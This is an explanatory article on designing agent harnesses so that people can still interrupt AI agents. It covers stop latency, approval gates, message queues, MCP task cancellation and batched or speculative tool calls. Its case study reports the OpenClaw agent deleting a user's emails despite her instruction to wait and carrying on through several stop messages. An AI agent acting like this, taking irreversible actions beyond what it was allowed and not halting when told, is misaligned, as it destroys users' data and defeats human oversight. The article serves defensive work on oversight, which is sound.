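# Designing agent interfaces so that people can still interrupt

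## How an agent acts and where a person can step in

An AI agent is software in which a language model carries out a task by acting on other systems as well as writing text. Coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex read files, edit them and run commands on the user's computer. Other agents send email, book travel or move money. The model itself only produces text. Some of that text is a tool call, a structured request to run a function, command or service that acts outside the model. Separate software, called the harness, runs the tool call, shows it to the user and enforces any permissions the user has set. Anthropic describes Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model inside it.

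Agents make mistakes, and a person who sees one coming may want to stop it. Whether they can depends partly on the model but largely on the interface around it. Developers decide whether the interface shows an action before it takes effect, how long a person can still stop it, and whether the stop command reaches whatever is running. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, argue that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability, so a very capable agent may still have to consult its user before each action.

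### One turn of an agent

Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* follows a small request to fix the failing tests in one file. The harness sends the model the user's message, the conversation so far and a list of available tools. The model replies with a tool call to run the test suite. The harness checks the call against its permission rules, runs the command and returns the output, which shows three failures. The model then calls tools to read two files, edit one of them and run the tests again. The tests pass, and the model writes a closing message with no tool call, which ends the loop and returns control to the user.

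Anthropic counts that session as four turns, one for each round trip between model and tools plus the closing message. OpenAI uses the word more broadly. In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), a turn runs from the user's input to the agent's reply and can include hundreds of tool calls. The broader sense is more useful for questions of interruption because it covers the period when the user does not have control. That period has no inherent limit, and Anthropic's development kit does not cap round trips or spending unless the developer sets a cap.

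A person can act at four places in the cycle: before a call, during it, between calls and after the turn.

Before a call runs, the permission check can prompt the user for approval. In Claude Code's manual mode, the agent asks before every file edit and shell command. Current versions instead start interactive terminal sessions in a mode that Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* calls "auto". In this mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into risky and acceptable ones) reviews most actions in the background before they run and blocks the risky ones without asking anybody. Refusing a call stops that call but not necessarily the plan behind it, because the model receives a rejection message instead of a result and typically tries another approach or reports that it could not proceed.

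While a call is running, a Claude Code user can press Escape to cancel it and make the agent wait for instructions. Cancelling stops the command from doing more work but does not bring back anything it has already deleted or sent.

The user can redirect the agent between tool calls by typing a message. A message sent while tools are running waits in a queue until those calls finish, and the model reads it before its next step. Pressing Escape and sending a message therefore take effect at different times, even if the user does both in the same second for the same reason.

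After the agent's turn ends, a person can only inspect the work and repair it. Claude Code takes a snapshot of each file before editing it, so the user can rewind the edits. Snapshots cannot reverse changes to databases, outside services or deployments, which happen on someone else's machine.

Developers can add their own checks through hooks, small programs that the harness runs at fixed points in the loop. Anthropic's list of common hooks includes ones that run before a tool executes, after it returns and when the agent finishes, but none that run during a call. Once a long command has started, stopping it depends mostly on a person pressing a stop key or on a time limit set in advance.

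### Synchronous, background and batched calls

Suppose a user asks an agent to tidy a folder, and the agent wrongly decides to delete ten files that the user needs and has not backed up. The agent can delete them in three ways.

With synchronous calls, the agent waits for each result before it goes on. It sends a call to delete the first file, the harness deletes it, and the model reads the confirmation before sending the call to delete the second. This leaves nine gaps between deletions in which the harness can prompt the user or the model can read a message from the user.

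A background (asynchronous) call returns immediately while the work it started keeps running. For example, an agent can start a clean-up job, get confirmation that it has started, and move on to another task while the job is still deleting files. The agent may write its final message and end its turn before the job finishes, which gives the user back control of the conversation but not of the deletion.

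In a batch, the model sends several calls together or writes one program that makes them all, and neither the model nor a person decides anything between calls. Here the agent writes a short script that loops over the ten files. Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling* gives the harmless example of checking the expenses of 20 employees. A model working call by call needs 20 round trips, while a single script runs all 20 lookups and returns only the names of those over their limit. On one project-management benchmark with 75 tools, this method cut billed input tokens (the units of text that a model reads) by roughly 38 percent with no change in accuracy.

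Batching tool calls in a script can still allow a permission check on every call. In Anthropic's design, the script pauses at each call until the developer's software supplies the result. But the model no longer reconsiders between calls, and the user can't send it a message there, because a reply to this kind of pending call may contain only tool results. Anthropic rates the method a weak fit for tools that need immediate user feedback between calls. An ordinary shell script gives even less opportunity to step in, because the harness receives the ten deletions inside it as a single command.

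Anthropic's kit runs tools that change something one at a time, even if the model has requested several at once, and runs tools simultaneously only if they are read-only. This avoids conflicts between edits. But ten deletions requested in a single reply are still a batch even when they run in sequence, because the model requests all ten before it receives any of the results.

### When an interruption succeeds

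An interruption is a race between a person and an action. The person has to notice the action, understand that it is wrong and decide to stop it. Then the stop command has to take effect, and the delay between the command and the moment the agent's actions cease is the stop latency. On the other side stands the point of no return, after which nobody can prevent or reverse the effect. The interruption succeeds if

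time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + stop latency ≤ time from the action becoming visible to its point of no return.

Nuclear safety engineers use a similar test. *Demonstrating the Feasibility and Reliability of Operator Manual Actions*, published by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 2007, covers the steps that plant staff take by hand during a fire. It defines the available time as the period from the cue for an action to the harm that follows if nobody acts, and requires staff to be able to diagnose the problem and carry out the action within that time. It also separates feasible actions from reliable ones. A crew that succeeds in one attempt out of three has shown that the action is feasible. For the action to be reliable, there must also be spare time to allow for locked doors, stiff handwheels, smoke and differences between crews. By the same reasoning,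 a successful demonstration of a stop button shows that stopping the agent is feasible, but not that it is reliable. The NRC treats a window of tens of minutes as short, while an agent deleting files may leave a person seconds to act.

To illustrate these terms with the ten files, suppose the agent deletes one file every four seconds, from second 0 to second 36, and the user sees nothing until the first deletion. Suppose also that the user needs three seconds to notice, four to understand and one to decide, and that the stop latency is one second. These figures are invented, and real reaction times vary a great deal with the task.

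| How the deletions run | Stop takes effect at | Last deletion at | Files lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous calls, one by one | 9 s | 36 s | 3 |
| Background job at the same pace; the stop command reaches it | 26 s | 36 s | 7 |
| Background job at the same pace; the user has to find and kill it | 38 s | 36 s | 10 |
| One script, at full speed | 9 s | under 1 s | 10 |

Background execution lengthens the left side of the condition. In the table, the time to notice is 20 seconds instead of three because the job's output is not in front of the user. In the third row, the stop latency also grows from one second to 13 because the stop key halts the agent but not the job. Batching mainly shortens the right side. The user reacts as quickly as before, but the deletions finish in under a second. Batching can also lengthen the time to understand, because working out what a program will do is harder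 than reading one file name. A typed message that waits for running calls to finish adds their remaining running time to the stop latency.

Even in the best row, the user loses the first file because its deletion becomes visible at the same moment it becomes irreversible. The right side of the condition is therefore zero, and no one can react fast enough. The first deletion serves as a warning for the other nine. When a single action does all the damage, such as one large payment or one email to the wrong person, there may be no such warning, and only a design that shows the action earlier or makes it final later can help.

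Designers can move the point of no return by changing the tool, though how far is open to some argument. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) treats approval as part of interaction design and reversibility as a property of the action itself, which depends on what the tool does and how practical a rollback is. This is right as far as it goes, since an approval prompt does not make a deletion any easier to undo, but designers also decide what the tool does. A delete command that moves files to a trash folder for 30 days has a much later point of no return than one that erases them, even though the user makes the same request.

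### Approval and the veto window

An interface can also hold an action back before it starts. It can require approval, so that the action runs only if a person says yes, or it can set a veto window, a fixed time after which the action runs unless a person has said no.

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long made this distinction. According to the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), Sheridan and Verplank drew up a ten-level scale of automation for undersea teleoperation, the remote control of underwater equipment, and Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) later refined it into a broader model. At the lowest level the human does everything, and at level 10 the computer acts on its own and ignores the human. At level 5 the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level 6 it gives the human a limited time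 to veto before it acts, and at level 7 it acts and then informs the human.

Levels 5 and 6 are adjacent, but they have opposite results when the user doesn't respond. If the user has gone to lunch, an agent that needs approval (level 5) does nothing, while an agent with a 30-second veto window (level 6) deletes the files. Researchers call the first management by consent and the second a form of management by exception. Requiring approval removes the deadline in the timing condition, because the agent cannot pass the point of no return until the person answers. A veto window only delays the deadline by a fixed amount, so the person still has to notice, understand, decide and respond before it closes.

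Requiring approval causes delay, and some actions, such as defending against a cyberattack in progress, lose their value if delayed. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) therefore lists time-criticality as a criterion for how much autonomy a security system should have, alongside consequence, reversibility, verifiability and exposure to adversaries.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) calls the ten-level scale "mind-limiting", arguing that a single line can only represent cases in which more automation means less human control. The objection has some force for agents, because the scale does not include stop latency. Two agents that act without asking are at about the same level, even if one halts within a second of a key press and the other has left a job running that the key does not stop. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens themselves divided automation into four stages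 (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), which allows for an agent that reads files freely but waits before deleting them.

Scales made for AI agents put the user's role first. Feng and colleagues name five roles, one for each level: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The approver, at the fourth level, approves actions only in specified risky situations. Approval is in the middle of the older scale but near the top of this one, perhaps because an agent that asks only occasionally has already done a lot without asking.

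Designers and researchers disagree about when a person should judge an agent's actions. Some think a person should approve consequential actions before they run. Others think the agent should keep working while software screens its actions and a person stands ready to interrupt. A third view is that the system should delay actions or keep them reversible, so a person can still judge them after the agent has acted.

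## Stop messages that wait in a queue

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, asked an AI agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent started deleting emails itself, and she could not stop it from her phone. The agent was OpenClaw, an open-source program that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue's post had close to ten million views by early March. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona, the researcher Kate Crawford raised the case as a problem of testing and accountability. Yue's screenshot of the chat also points to the narrower problem of how a user's message reaches an agent that is already working.

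### Three minutes of messages

Yue had told the agent "don't action until I tell you to". Willison (2026) reproduces her post and describes the screenshot, which shows the agent's commands appearing in the chat as it runs them, along with the model's code comments. In one comment, the model announces a "nuclear option" of trashing everything in the inbox older than 15 February that is not on a list to keep.

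At 6:00 pm Yue asked, "What's going on? Can you describe what you're doing". At 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 "Stop don't do anything", and at 6:03 "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one with the comment "Keep looping until we clear everything old". Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted the agent. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that she killed all the processes on it.

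Yue did her part of the timing condition quickly. The interface showed her the commands, and by 6:01 she had noticed them, understood that they were wrong and decided to stop them. The stop latency after that was at least two minutes, since she was still typing at 6:03.

Windows Central reports that Yue lost hundreds of emails, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records only that the agent tried to delete them. In the posts that Willison and Windows Central quote, Yue does not say whether she got the mail back. Gmail normally keeps trashed messages for 30 days, so she could probably have restored them if the commands did what their comments described.

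### The lost instruction

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a long session nears that limit, the harness compacts it, replacing the earlier conversation with a summary so the agent can continue. Yue had used the same routine on a small test inbox for weeks without trouble. Her real inbox was much larger, and by her account it triggered a compaction in which the agent lost the instruction to wait.

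Some of the evidence does not fit Yue's diagnosis well. Gizmodo's *Meta Exec Learns the Hard Way* reports that the agent later said it remembered the approval rule and had "violated" it. This is weak evidence, because a model's explanation of its own past behaviour is often unreliable, and Yue may have reminded it of the rule by then. She had also deleted the instructions to "be proactive" that she found in the agent's configuration files, but thought she might have missed one.

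Whatever the cause, the requirement for approval seems to have existed only as a sentence in the conversation. OpenClaw can also require approval in the harness. In release notes from the same week, OpenClaw (2026) describes fixes to its "exec approvals", which check commands against a list of permitted ones and can ask the user about the rest. Compaction can't remove such a rule because the rule isn't in the text being summarised.

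After the deletions, the agent apologised and wrote itself a "hard rule" to show its plan and get explicit approval before acting. A rule in a memory file may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the model still has to read and follow it.

### What happens to a message sent mid-turn

OpenClaw works on one turn at a time in each conversation, so it needs a rule for messages that arrive during a turn. OpenClaw's *Command Queue* (3 January 2026) describes several modes. Collect mode holds messages until the turn ends, then merges them into a single new turn. Followup mode also holds messages but gives each its own turn. Steer mode puts the message into the turn in progress. Interrupt mode aborts the turn and starts a new one with the newest message.

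Collect was the default in January. Steer became the default in version 2026.4.29, which OpenClaw (2026) released at the end of April, and it was still the default in November. An installation with default settings in February would therefore have held Yue's messages until the agent had finished deleting.

Steer mode would not necessarily have helped, because a steering message, like one typed to Claude Code, waits for running tool calls to finish. Suppose the model asks for ten deletions in one reply, and the user types "not those files" while the third is running. OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, as it stood in July 2026, gives the order of events:

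1. The model's reply arrives with its ten tool calls.
2. The harness runs all ten, while the user's message sits in the queue.
3. The harness marks the end of that round.
4. It takes the waiting messages out of the queue.
5. It adds them to the conversation and calls the model again.

The model therefore receives "not those files" only after the tenth file is gone. OpenClaw's harness waited for the result of every tool call in the batch before it called the model again, so that each result stayed paired with its request.

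OpenClaw's developers have changed this rule at least twice in 2026. In January, a steering message cancelled the calls that had not yet started. By July, the harness ran the whole batch before acting on the message. By November, according to the newer version of OpenClaw's *Steering queue*, the harness was again checking for messages between sequential calls. If one is waiting, it skips the remaining calls and gives the model a placeholder result for each to indicate that the tool did not run. In the example, this saves seven files, but it would save none if the harness launched the ten calls in parallel.

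| Mode | Call already running | Calls requested but not started | When the model reads the message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collect | Finishes | Run | After the turn, merged with other waiting messages |
| Followup | Finishes | Run | After the turn, as a turn of its own |
| Steer (July 2026) | Finishes | Run | After the batch, before the model's next step |
| Steer (November 2026) | Finishes | Skipped if sequential, run if parallel | After the batch ends or the harness skips the rest |
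| Interrupt | Aborted with the turn | Do not run | At the start of a new turn |

The November rule has a gap at the start of each reply. The harness starts the first call in a series without checking the queue, so a correction that arrives just before that call does not stop it. In a series of ten deletions, one file is lost, but if the only call is a large payment, all the money is sent despite the correction.

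The November version also adds a "Send now" link under a waiting message in OpenClaw's own control panel. Clicking it interrupts the running tool without ending the turn, and the model then reads the message. If the tool cannot stop safely, the panel shows that the message is still waiting and why. Someone writing from WhatsApp does not see this panel.

Interfaces can also mislead people about whether the agent has read a message. In January, and still in November, OpenClaw turned on the typing indicator, in chat apps that supported it, as soon as a message entered the queue. According to the documentation, this is meant to keep the user's experience unchanged during the wait. A person who has just typed "Do not do that" and sees the agent apparently typing a reply has good reason to think it has read the message.

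### Which words count as a stop

OpenClaw already had a stop command that bypassed the queue. Sending "/stop" aborts the current turn, clears the waiting messages and stops any helper agents that the turn has started. The words "stop", "esc", "abort", "wait", "exit" and "interrupt" did the same, but only when one of them was the entire message. The code in OpenClaw's *fix(auto-reply): expand standalone stop phrases* shows that the harness trimmed spaces and ignored capitals before comparing the message with this list. "STOP OPENCLAW" therefore did not match, and neither did anything else Yue typed in those three minutes.

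All of her messages therefore probably failed the match and joined the queue, and the model would have read them together once the deletions were over. This assumes that she was running a version with the six-word list and had left the queue mode on its default, and she has not published the logs that would settle it. If she had switched to steer, the model could have read her messages between batches and carried on regardless. The summary in OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* describes the agent as having ignored her commands, which would be accurate in that case but not if the messages were still in the queue, because the model would not yet have received them.

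The two failures need different fixes. A model that reads a stop command and continues needs better training, or a harness that does not leave the decision to the model. More training would not have saved any of Yue's email, because the command never reached the model, which might have obeyed it.

OpenClaw's developers changed the phrase list within days, in version 2026.2.24, which the update feed dates to 02:59 UTC on 25 February. The new list includes "stop openclaw" and "stop don't do anything", both word for word from Yue's screenshot, along with "please stop" and several variants. The harness now also ignores punctuation at the end, so "STOP OPENCLAW!!!" works. The release added stop words in other languages, including Spanish, Chinese, Hindi and Arabic.

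"Do not do that" was added later. The tests in the original code change required the harness not to treat it as a stop command, but the release notes list that exact phrase as one. Three of Yue's four messages would now halt the agent, and the fourth was a question. The code change does not name her, but the overlap leaves little doubt that her messages prompted it.

The new list still matches only whole messages, so "Stop, those are my tax emails" goes into the queue like any other remark. The matching is this strict because people also write "stop using bullet points" or "wait for the invoice before you reply" without wanting to end the turn. But adding phrases after each accident will always leave out others that frightened users might type.

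### Stops that the harness enforces and messages that the model reads

OpenClaw's phrase list is an attempt to use one text box for two kinds of message. Some messages are commands to the harness, and ordinary code carries them out. The rest are text for the model, which has to receive, understand and act on them. If the account above is right, Yue's messages to the model failed twice, first when compaction removed her original instruction and then when the queue held back the later ones.

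A stop that the harness enforces does not depend on what the model remembers or intends. According to OpenClaw's current documentation, a request to stop in ordinary language, whether queued or steered, does not confirm that the turn has stopped, while a recognised stop command uses a separate cancellation path and reports the actual outcome.

If the harness aborts a turn while messages are still waiting, the next message can start a new turn and set the agent working again. In OpenClaw's *Command queue*, stopping the whole conversation therefore cancels the waiting turns before the active one. The harness also has to wait until the work has halted before confirming the stop. Until the April release, some of OpenClaw's abort requests returned while the agent was still finishing.

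A harness stop is crude because it can't stop the deletions Yue wanted to prevent without also stopping a summary she might have wanted the agent to finish. A message can specify which task to stop, which is why most products offer both.

Replit, whose coding agent builds and edits software in the browser, gives users separate controls for steering the agent, queueing a message and stopping work. Replit's *Steer or queue follow-up messages* explains that steering sends a message into the current turn, while queueing saves it for the next one. Steering is the default, and a keyboard shortcut switches to the other option for a single message. Queued messages stay visible in a drawer above the text box, where the user can edit, reorder or delete them, or move one into the current turn. A Stop button in the status bar interrupts the active work.

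With a button, users don't have to guess which words the software will recognise. The drawer also shows that a message has not been read yet, which a chat on a phone may not do. But a person in a hurry may still type "stop" into the text box out of habit, and Replit treats that as a steering message by default. Recognising the obvious words is therefore still useful in a harness with a button.

The Apodex Team's *Apodex 1.1* (August 2026) instead trains the model to handle messages that arrive mid-task. Apodex 1.1 is a model and harness for long research and office tasks, in which a lead agent divides the work among helpers and records the plan on a shared task board. The training examples show people writing in to correct a fact, change a priority, add a file, ask about progress, or pause, resume or cancel the work. The model learns to work out what each message changes and what can continue.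 A corrected fact invalidates only the parts of the plan that relied on it, and a question about progress gets a short answer while the helpers keep working. If the user changes the goal itself, the system starts a new task and carries over whatever is still valid.

The team accurately describes its contribution as "not an interrupt button". The harness passes a message to the model before the model's next action, so a tool call already in progress is unaffected. A "cancel" then takes effect only if the model reads it correctly. This is a real improvement on a queue for redirecting a long piece of research, because the user can correct one premise without losing hours of unrelated work. But it is a poor substitute for a stop command when an agent is deleting email, since the model may misread the message and the deletions may continue while it decides.

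The two approaches can work together if the halt comes first. The harness can stop launching tool calls as soon as any message arrives, let the model read it, and resume if the user only wanted a progress report. OpenClaw's interrupt mode is cruder, because it abandons the turn for every message, however trivial. A pause would add a few seconds per message, which seems worthwhile when the agent is deleting things and wasteful when it is only reading. It would also stop only the work that the harness still controls. In OpenClaw, for example, interrupting an agent's wait for a background command leaves the command running.

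## Tool calls that run in the background or in batches

A user can stop a background command on their own computer by finding the process and killing it, as Yue did with her agent. Many agents also start work on other companies' servers, where the user can only ask for it to stop. Agents often start this work through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The harness contains an MCP client, which sends the tool call, and the tool's provider runs an MCP server, which carries it out. By default the client waits for the result, but a feature called Tasks lets the server reply at once and do the work in the background.

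### From request to result

Vaswani (2026), in *Handle long-running MCP tool calls with the MCP Tasks extension*, prints the messages for a tool that writes a report:

1. The client sends the call, with the report's topic and tone and a flag to show that it can handle background tasks.
2. The server replies immediately with a task handle. This contains an ID, the status "working", a lifetime of five minutes and a suggested wait of one second between status checks.
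3. The client polls the server, which means that it keeps sending the ID and getting back the current status.
4. Once the report is ready, the next reply has the status "completed" and includes the text.

The job took 30 seconds. The in-progress reply that Vaswani prints contains the word "working" and gives the same time for creation and last update, so a person watching could tell that the job existed but not how far it had got. A server can add a message such as "4 of 10 files deleted", but the extension's specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, makes this message optional and lets the client choose whether to show it.

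A task can also pause to ask a question. Its status changes to "input_required", the next status reply contains the question, and the client sends back the person's answer. *Tasks*, the Model Context Protocol's current overview, suggests using this for approval gates. A deletion tool could ask before deleting each file, but only if its provider has built that in. The user's harness can hold back the original call, but not the separate steps the server then takes.

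According to the overview, keeping a connection open is impractical beyond a few seconds because many clients and network intermediaries impose time limits. Polling also lets a client that crashes resume with the same ID, so the user can still check or cancel the job.

The client may hide the polling and give the agent only the final result. The agent then waits as it would for a synchronous call, and the call looks slow to the user. Pressing the stop key may end only the wait and leave the task running on the server, unless the client also sends a cancel request.

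### What changed in July 2026

The Model Context Protocol's maintainers added Tasks as an experiment in November 2025 and moved a redesigned version into an official extension in July 2026. The November specification, *Tasks*, differs from the extension in five ways that affect interruption.

| | November 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses background execution | The client, if the tool allows it | The server, if the client supports tasks |
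| Questions during a task | Need a connection that blocks until the task ends | Arrive in the next status reply |
| List of running tasks | Available if the server supports it | Removed |
| Progress notifications | Supported | Not supported |
| Cancel request | Server should try to stop and must mark the task cancelled | Server must acknowledge the request but need not stop |

In November, each tool declared whether it required, allowed or forbade background execution. The client had to fetch the list of tools first, because it was not allowed to request background execution from a tool that did not support it. The Model Context Protocol's design record calls this negotiation fragile and "easy to get wrong". A single flag now replaces it, and the server decides whether a call runs in the background. When a harness asks the user to approve a call, it therefore cannot show whether the action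 will finish while the agent waits or continue after the agent's turn has ended.

A harness could avoid this by leaving the flag out of calls that delete or send something. The client sends the flag with each request, and the server must not create a task for a request that lacks it, so the server would have to do the work while the client waits, or return an error. This would keep the call in the foreground but would not make the work on the server any easier to stop.

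The blocking connections came from how the November version handled questions. A client that received "input_required" had to open a second request, which stayed open until the whole task finished. Many developers did not want to maintain such connections, and MCP has since banned the unsolicited server requests that they carried. The new arrangement probably helps the user a little, because the client needs one fewer step to show a question. But a client that relies on polling still receives questions and other updates only at the next status check. At the five-second interval in the specification's examples, this can lengthen the time to notice by up to five seconds.

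The designers removed task listing because servers often cannot tell whose tasks are whose. Some servers have no user accounts, and MCP no longer has sessions that could group one client's requests. A list might then show one user's tasks to another, who could read the results or cancel the work. This is a good reason, but without a list, a harness that crashes before saving a task's ID can no longer check or cancel the task, and the job runs to its end. The specification recommends saving IDs to permanent storage, and a harness that does so can build its own list of running jobs.

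Without progress notifications, the user depends on the optional status message to see how far a job has got. Servers may also send status changes without waiting for the next check, but they aren't required to.

Cancellation matters most for stop latency. Under the July rules, a server is "not obligated to actually stop the work". The designers point out that on many systems a separate worker process decides whether and when to stop. In the November version, the server replied to a cancel request with the task's state at that moment, which the client could often have learned from its next status check.

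Suppose a server is deleting the ten files in the background, one every four seconds, and its worker checks for cancel requests every 15 seconds. At second 17, after five deletions, the user asks it to stop. The worker finds the request at second 30, after three more deletions. Under the November rules, the server had to mark the task "cancelled" at second 17, and that status stayed even if the work continued to the end. Under the July rules, the status can remain "working" until the worker stops, and a job that finishes anyway can end as "completed". The stop latency is 13 seconds in both cases, but the user could not have seen it from the November status.

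The extension also allows a client to stop tracking a task as soon as it sends the cancel request. An interface that does this can't show the user whether the job stopped. A better interface would display "stop requested" and keep polling until the server returns a final status.

### Several calls in one reply

With batches, the stop key may work perfectly and still be useless, because the actions happen too close together. *TomasuLLM* (2026), which presents a method for speeding up agents, gives a formula for the time that a whole task takes if the calls in each batch run in parallel:

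total time = sum over all rounds of (model's time + time of the slowest call in the batch).

Suppose the model needs 3.5 seconds to write a reply and each deletion takes half a second. Ten deletions, one per round, take 40 seconds. Ten parallel deletions in one round take four seconds, if writing ten calls takes no longer than writing one. All ten deletions happen in the last half-second, before a person could react to the first, and a correction typed during that time waits in the queue.

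The harness still receives ten separate calls, so it can show them to the user or ask about each one before running any.

### Programs that call tools

In programmatic tool calling, the model writes a program that makes its tool calls. A loop in the program can make any number of calls, and people may not know how many until it runs. OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* describes a version in which the model writes JavaScript and OpenAI runs it in an isolated environment with no direct network access. The program can affect the outside world only through tools the developer has enabled. For each tool, the developer chooses whether the model may call it directly, from a program, or both. Direct calling is the default in both OpenAI's and Anthropic's versions.

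OpenAI recommends calling tools from a program for stages with predictable steps, where code can filter, join or count the results. It recommends direct calls by default for writes and approval-sensitive actions, "to preserve a clear authorization boundary". Its sample instructions for a stock-keeping task let a program compare stock with demand, but reserve direct calls for approval before any inventory change.

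Following this advice probably sacrifices little performance or efficiency, judging by where Anthropic found gains. On web research benchmarks, programs improved performance by 11 percent on average and used 24 percent fewer input tokens. In production, requests that offered the model 10 to 49 tools typically used 20 to 40 percent fewer tokens. But on a customer-service benchmark where the agent makes only one or two calls at a time, scores did not change and costs rose by about 8 percent. Much of the saving comes from keeping bulky results out of the text the model reads. A deletion or a payment usually returns a short confirmation, so there is little to filter out, although a program would still save the model's thinking time between calls. OpenAI gives no figures, but tells developers to compare both methods on their own tasks and to measure safety outcomes along with cost and speed.

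A program can still pause for approval if the developer keeps the approval step. OpenAI's approval setting for MCP tools can halt a program until somebody approves the call. A program also pauses when it calls one of the developer's own functions, as in Anthropic's design, so the developer's software can ask the user before running the function. OpenAI advises checking permissions on every call and requiring approval for high-impact actions, whether the model or a program makes the call.

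Each call also carries a label that identifies its caller, so a harness can refuse any deletion that comes from a program. This check is useful with Anthropic's version because its documentation says only that the developer's setting "guides" Claude towards one route or the other.

The interface determines what the user sees at such a pause. In OpenAI's version, the response that contains the first pending call also contains the program's code, so the interface can show the whole loop before any file is deleted. But many users cannot read code. Asking separately about each of the ten deletions is clearer, but repeated prompts can lead people to approve without looking.

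In Anthropic's version, a call also fails inside the running code if no result arrives within about four minutes, and Claude typically tries it again. A user who has been away may come back to two approval prompts for the same action. If the developer's software doesn't withdraw the first one, approving both could send a payment twice.

Some calls can get past this kind of gate. OpenAI lets programs call a shell tool, and a single shell command can contain all ten deletions. The developer's software also can't ask for approval of calls to tools that OpenAI runs, unless OpenAI provides an approval setting for them. Anthropic is stricter about some tools. Claude can operate a computer's screen or a web browser only through direct calls, and programs can't use tools from Anthropic's MCP connector.

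### Rules for order and cancellation

Harness designers can put back some of the gaps that batches remove. *Sema Code* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding-agent framework that developers can build into other products. Like Anthropic's kit, it runs calls in parallel only if they are read-only. If any call in a batch writes something or runs a shell command, the framework runs the whole batch in sequence. This is again meant to avoid conflicts, but it also leaves gaps in which a person can stop the agent.

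Sema Code handles interrupts at four points in a batch of tool calls: after the model has requested the calls, before each call starts, while a call is running, and after the batch has finished. If the user aborts during the third of ten deletions, the framework skips the last seven. An ordinary message would not stop them, because it waits in a queue until the agent is idle.

The main agent can delegate parts of its work to helper agents, called sub-agents, and the same abort signal reaches all of them. Sub-agents cannot create their own sub-agents, so there is only one level to stop.

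Sema Code is less helpful with long shell commands. When a synchronous command exceeds its time limit, the framework moves it to the background instead of killing it, even though neither the user nor the model asked for that. Wang and colleagues reasonably want to avoid losing a long build or test run, but the time limit then no longer caps the damage that a wrong command can do. The agent can end the background job with a separate termination signal, and the framework checks the job's output less and less often as it runs.

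Wang and colleagues built two products on the framework, an editor extension and a messaging platform, to show that one engine can serve both. They did not benchmark the individual mechanisms or test the system under heavy load, so we can't tell from their work how long an abort takes.

*Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness that settles the permissions for every call in a batch before running any of them. For each call, the harness grants permission, refuses it or asks a person. If an agent tries to delete ten files and policy requires approval for deletions, the user answers all ten requests before any file is deleted. This could also help the user understand what the agent is doing. If the harness instead checked permission just before each call, the user might approve nine deletions before the tenth file name reveals that the agent has the wrong folder.

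After that, the approved calls run without another decision. Calls to the same tool run in sequence, but calls to different tools, such as a deletion and an email, may run at the same time. Sema Code would run them one after the other.

In Agentao, a user can cancel a whole turn, a single call or a sub-agent working in the background. The harness passes the cancellation to tools that support it and records how each call ended. A tool without that support presumably keeps running, a weakness MCP shares. When the harness refuses or cancels a call, it also instructs the model not to attempt the same thing another way. Jin and colleagues describe the design and give three worked examples, but they did no quantitative evaluation.

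### Calls that start before the agent needs them

Some systems predict the model's next tool call and run it while the model is still working out its next step, then discard the result if the prediction was wrong. Mohammadi, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost Tool Calls*, liken this to the way processors guess which instructions will come next. The agent may abandon these speculative calls, whereas parallel calls all belong to a plan it has chosen.

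Running tool calls speculatively, before the model requests them, can make an interruption impossible. If the interface shows only the calls that the model has requested, a speculative deletion becomes irreversible before the user can see it.

Researchers therefore restrict which calls may start early. *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025) allows only stateless, lightweight tools such as web search and file access. *Speculate While You Reason* (2026) also assumes that tools change nothing, and suggests dry runs, rollback or human confirmation for those that do. *AOSpec* (2026) allows tools with side effects but runs them inside sandboxes, isolated environments that can reverse changes to files and processes. It still excludes calls whose effects a sandbox cannot isolate.

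*Speculative Interaction Agents* (Hooper, Kang and colleagues, 2026) applies speculation to voice assistants, which can start work while the user is still talking. The researchers sorted the tools by hand into those that only read and those that change something. A call that changes something waits until the user has finished speaking and the model has stopped revising its plan. Until then the model can alter or remove the call, so if the user says "email Sam, no, wait, email Alex", the assistant need not send anything to Sam.

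With OpenAI's commercial voice model, this reduced the average delay on a set of personal-assistant tasks from 7.6 to 4.4 seconds, while accuracy fell from 54.9 to 53.2 percent. The held calls run once the user finishes the request. Hooper and colleagues call this signal a "final confirmation", but the user does not confirm anything. A user who has second thoughts a moment later may be too late to stop the calls.

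An alternative is to start any call early if the system is confident enough in its prediction. *SPECMEM* (Song, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a simulation with streams of 400 calls, about 45 percent of which had irreversible effects, such as moving money or deleting data. The system predicted that each user would repeat their last call to the same tool, so it was wrong when the user wanted a different target.

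| Rule for starting a call early | Wrong irreversible actions per stream | Harmless early calls per stream |
|---|---|---|
| Start every predicted call | 124 | 255 |
| Start irreversible calls only above a confidence threshold | 40 | 244 |
| Never start irreversible calls early | 0 | 214 |

The zero follows from the rule itself, as Song and colleagues acknowledge, and depends on someone labelling the tools correctly. The simulation is more useful for showing how often the rule causes delay. About 41 correct predictions per stream had to wait until the model confirmed them. We can infer little about real use from the count of 124, because it depends on how often the simulated users changed their targets.

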